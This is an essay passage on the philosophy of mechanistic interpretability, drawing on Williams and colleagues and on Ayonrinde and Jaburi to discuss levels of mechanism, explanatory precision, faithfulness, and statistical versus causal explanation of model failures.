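Philosophers who defend mechanistic interpretability don't think we have to choose between listing weights and collecting statistics. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard philosophical account, on which a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. In an explanation of how an animal sees, the firing of a nerve cell may be a single step, but the firing has its own mechanism, which involves channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real, and researchers choose a level according to what they want to do.

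Sparse autoencoders can divide a network's activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true parts, but Williams and colleagues think there may be no single true set. One way of dividing up a network might be best for controlling its outputs, and another for detecting deception.

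They also deny that studying mechanisms is an alternative to studying behaviour. Researchers have to describe a phenomenon before they can look for the mechanism behind it, and patterns of errors, which are statistical descriptions, provide clues to the algorithm. If a model's wrong sums are usually off by exactly ten, for example, that would suggest that it works out the last digit separately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains, in a way that people can understand and apply to new cases. They quote a saying from the field that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". How precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires more detail than steering it roughly.

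If this is what a mechanistic explanation is, Putnam's peg and Dennett's broker don't count against it, and most of the dispute about detail is settled. The peg and the board are rigid parts with sizes, and an account of how they fit together already describes a mechanism. Likewise, the account of modular addition by circles mentions angles and cosines but hardly any individual weights. Putnam and Dennett have good arguments against someone who thinks that having a network's weights, or being able to simulate it, amounts to a full explanation. Interpretability researchers don't think so, which is why they look for structural explanations.

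Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a reason not to rely on statistics alone, which is that a fact can change an event's probability without causing the event. One older philosophical theory would still count that fact as an explanation. If a customer-service model fails on 2% of questions in Portuguese and 0.1% of all questions, the theory implies that the language partly explains a failure on a Portuguese question. But if customers who write in Portuguese mostly ask about a product that the training data didn't cover, translating their questions into English wouldn't help. A mechanistic explanation has to trace the steps from the question to the wrong answer, so it should show whether the language or the product is responsible. The mechanists are clearly right on this point, and a company that wants to fix the failures needs such an explanation.

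Their answer is less complete for populations of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness to a model over a distribution of inputs as how closely the explanation's steps match the model's activations on those inputs. So a researcher must specify a population of inputs before she can say how faithful her explanation is. An explanation could match almost perfectly on English questions but badly on Portuguese ones, and its overall score would then depend on the proportion of each.

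They also distinguish mechanistic explanations from explanations by general laws, so explaining a network by a scaling law is not mechanistic interpretability by definition. They accept that a low-level explanation may not lead to a higher-level one, just as physicists don't know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws of particles. They also accept that an account of a single model may not explain a system of many interacting agents, as knowledge of one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

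If a company replaced its model with one that worked quite differently but failed at the same rate, the number of complaints it received each day would hardly change. The failure rate therefore explains the total in the same way that the peg's shape explains why it doesn't fit. Sober could reply that going through every run would also explain the total, and that preferring the shorter explanation is a matter of taste. But the longer explanation includes every question customers asked, so a defender of redundancy who relies on it has gone beyond the network's mechanism. Both explanations include facts about the customers, which she couldn't have learned from the weights.
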